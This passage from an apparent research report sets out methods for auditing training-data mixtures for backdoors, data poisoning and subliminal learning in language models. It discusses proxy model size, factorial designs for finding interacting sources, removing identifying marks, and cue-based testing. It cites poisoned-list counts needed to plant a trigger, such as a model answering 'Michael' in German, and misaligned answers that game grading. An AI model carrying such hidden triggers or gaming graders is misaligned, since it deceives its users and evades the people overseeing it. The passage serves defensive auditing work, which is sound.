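Shrinking the model is safer than training on a sample of the data. Sampling would take even less compute, but it can hide an effect. Clarke and colleagues found that the same share of poison can produce a strong backdoor when the training set is large and none when it is small. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn to answer Michael in German. A one-tenth sample of that mixture would contain only about 50 poisoned lists. The same sampling would reduce Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents to about 25, and even 100 were too few.

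Testing on a smaller model can also understate the effects of training data. *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behavior faster from small amounts of poisoned data. Other effects appear only above a certain size. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, removing viral proteins significantly worsened predictions about mutations only in the models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters. Smaller models had gained less from the viral data. Someone who used one of them as a proxy would have concluded that the viral data hardly mattered for this ability.

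An audit's result can also depend on the proxy's model family. Qwen3-8B learned the German backdoor from about 500 poisoned lists, but the smaller Gemma 3 4B needed a few thousand, in a training set of 30,000. Subliminal learning is also weak or absent when the teacher and student start from different models, so an audit that uses a proxy from another family could miss it entirely.

Chen and colleagues tested how well results carry over from weaker to stronger models. They gave a language model the outcomes for weaker models trained on the same data and asked it to forecast the outcome for a stronger one. Its forecasts and a majority vote among the weaker models were both less accurate than the system that only read the data. The weaker models' results may still be informative if someone finds a better way to use them.

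A proxy model that misbehaves is a useful warning, but good behavior in a proxy is weak evidence that the full model will behave well. Training proxies of several sizes would take more compute but could show whether an effect grows with model size.

### Finding which sources act together

If a proxy misbehaves, the next step is to find which parts of the mixture are responsible. One option is to train on each source alone, on all the sources together, and on all but one, leaving out each source in turn. This takes nine runs for four sources and 41 for twenty. Testing each source only on its own would have missed most of the misalignment in Clarke and colleagues' experiment with inoculation prompts.

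These runs can still leave the cause unclear. Suppose there are four sources, A to D, and a behavior appears whenever a mixture contains A and B, or C and D. No source produces it alone, and removing any one source from the full mixture leaves one pair intact, so the behavior still appears. The nine runs would show that the behavior requires a combination, but not which sources must be combined.

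A full factorial design, which tests every combination, would reveal both pairs. For four sources it needs 2⁴ = 16 runs, counting the untrained starting model. A half design keeps only the mixtures with an even number of sources:

| Sources in the mixture | Runs in the full design | Runs in the half design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 4 | 0 |
| Two | 6 | 6 |
| Three | 4 | 0 |
| All four | 1 | 1 |
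| Total | 16 | 8 |

The full design measures the interaction between A and B four times: with neither C nor D present, with C, with D, and with both. If the runs are equally noisy, the average of these four measurements has the same standard error as a single run, half the standard error of an estimate from only four runs. The same sixteen runs estimate the other five pairwise interactions equally precisely. They also show whether a third source changes an interaction, for example by suppressing it.

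The half design loses some of this information. If a behavior appears only in the mixture of all four sources, it might require all four or only a particular three, and the eight runs can't show which. The half design also confuses pairs. Writing *f*(AB) for the rate after training on A and B, the estimated interaction between them is

½[*f*(none) + *f*(AB) + *f*(CD) + *f*(ABCD) − *f*(AC) − *f*(AD) − *f*(BC) − *f*(BD)].

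The same formula also estimates the interaction between C and D. If A and B together produce a behavior in 72% of answers and nothing else matters, the estimate is ½(72 + 72) = 72 points. It is also 72 if C and D are responsible instead. In a case this clear, the auditor can identify the pair by comparing the separate runs for AB and CD, but that comparison is much less reliable when the effects are small and the runs noisy. If one pair raises the rate and the other lowers it by the same amount, the estimate is zero.

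A full design for ten sources needs 1,024 runs. Sixteen runs can cover eight sources, but their 28 pairs then fall into seven groups of four, and the design estimates only the combined interaction of each group. The auditor can retest the groups with large estimates.

As with clustering by topic, even a full design can miss a joint effect if both parts come from the same source. The design also tests each source in only one amount. The German backdoor was strongest when roughly a third of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were, so whether a source seems to matter can depend on the amount chosen.

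### Removing marks and testing for cues

Some joint effects depend on a mark that distinguishes one source from another, such as Michael's name in the poisoned lists. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing such marks, including templates and tags that identify the model that wrote a text, before mixing data. They have not tested this as a defense, although removing the names did eliminate the German backdoor in every setting they tried. Editing text this way takes little effort, but the auditor has to know which marks to look for.

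Some marks, such as a document's subject area, are impossible to remove. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialized models. Clarke and colleagues point out that if one of the specialized models has an unwanted trait, its subject area could serve as the trigger and the other models' outputs as the clean data. If a student is trained on the outputs of separate models for math, programming and law, and the law model has the trait, the student might show it only when someone asks about law.

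Other marks are useful. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, tags helped a model discount unreliable definitions, and an inoculation prompt works only because it marks the bad examples. If the poison is strong enough to work without clean data, removing its mark may also make the unwanted behavior appear everywhere, though ordinary tests would then be more likely to catch it.

After training, an auditor can test the model under the cues in its training data by collecting the system prompts, user names, templates and formatting instructions that occur there and adding them to ordinary test questions. If a behavior appears in 10% of answers under some cue, 29 answers give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a rate of 1%, this takes 299 answers. Testing a thousand cues would take 29,000 answers for the 10% rate and 299,000 for the 1% rate, which usually takes little compute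 compared with training.

A cue can work without exactly matching the one used in training. Clarke and colleagues tested their model with a new prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but did not describe gaming the grading. The model gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% under the original prompt and 5.0% for the untrained model under the new one. An auditor could therefore test one example from each group of similar cues, though weak effects would be easier to miss. An auditor who finds one backdoor still has reason to look for others, since the team also trained a single model to answer five different names in five different languages.

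Behaviors that require two cues at once are harder to find because a thousand cues form 499,500 pairs. An auditor may also have only the fine-tuning data and so miss cues from pretraining. A test for misaligned answers would not detect that a model answers Michael in German, so it helps to compare answers with and without each cue and look for any consistent difference.
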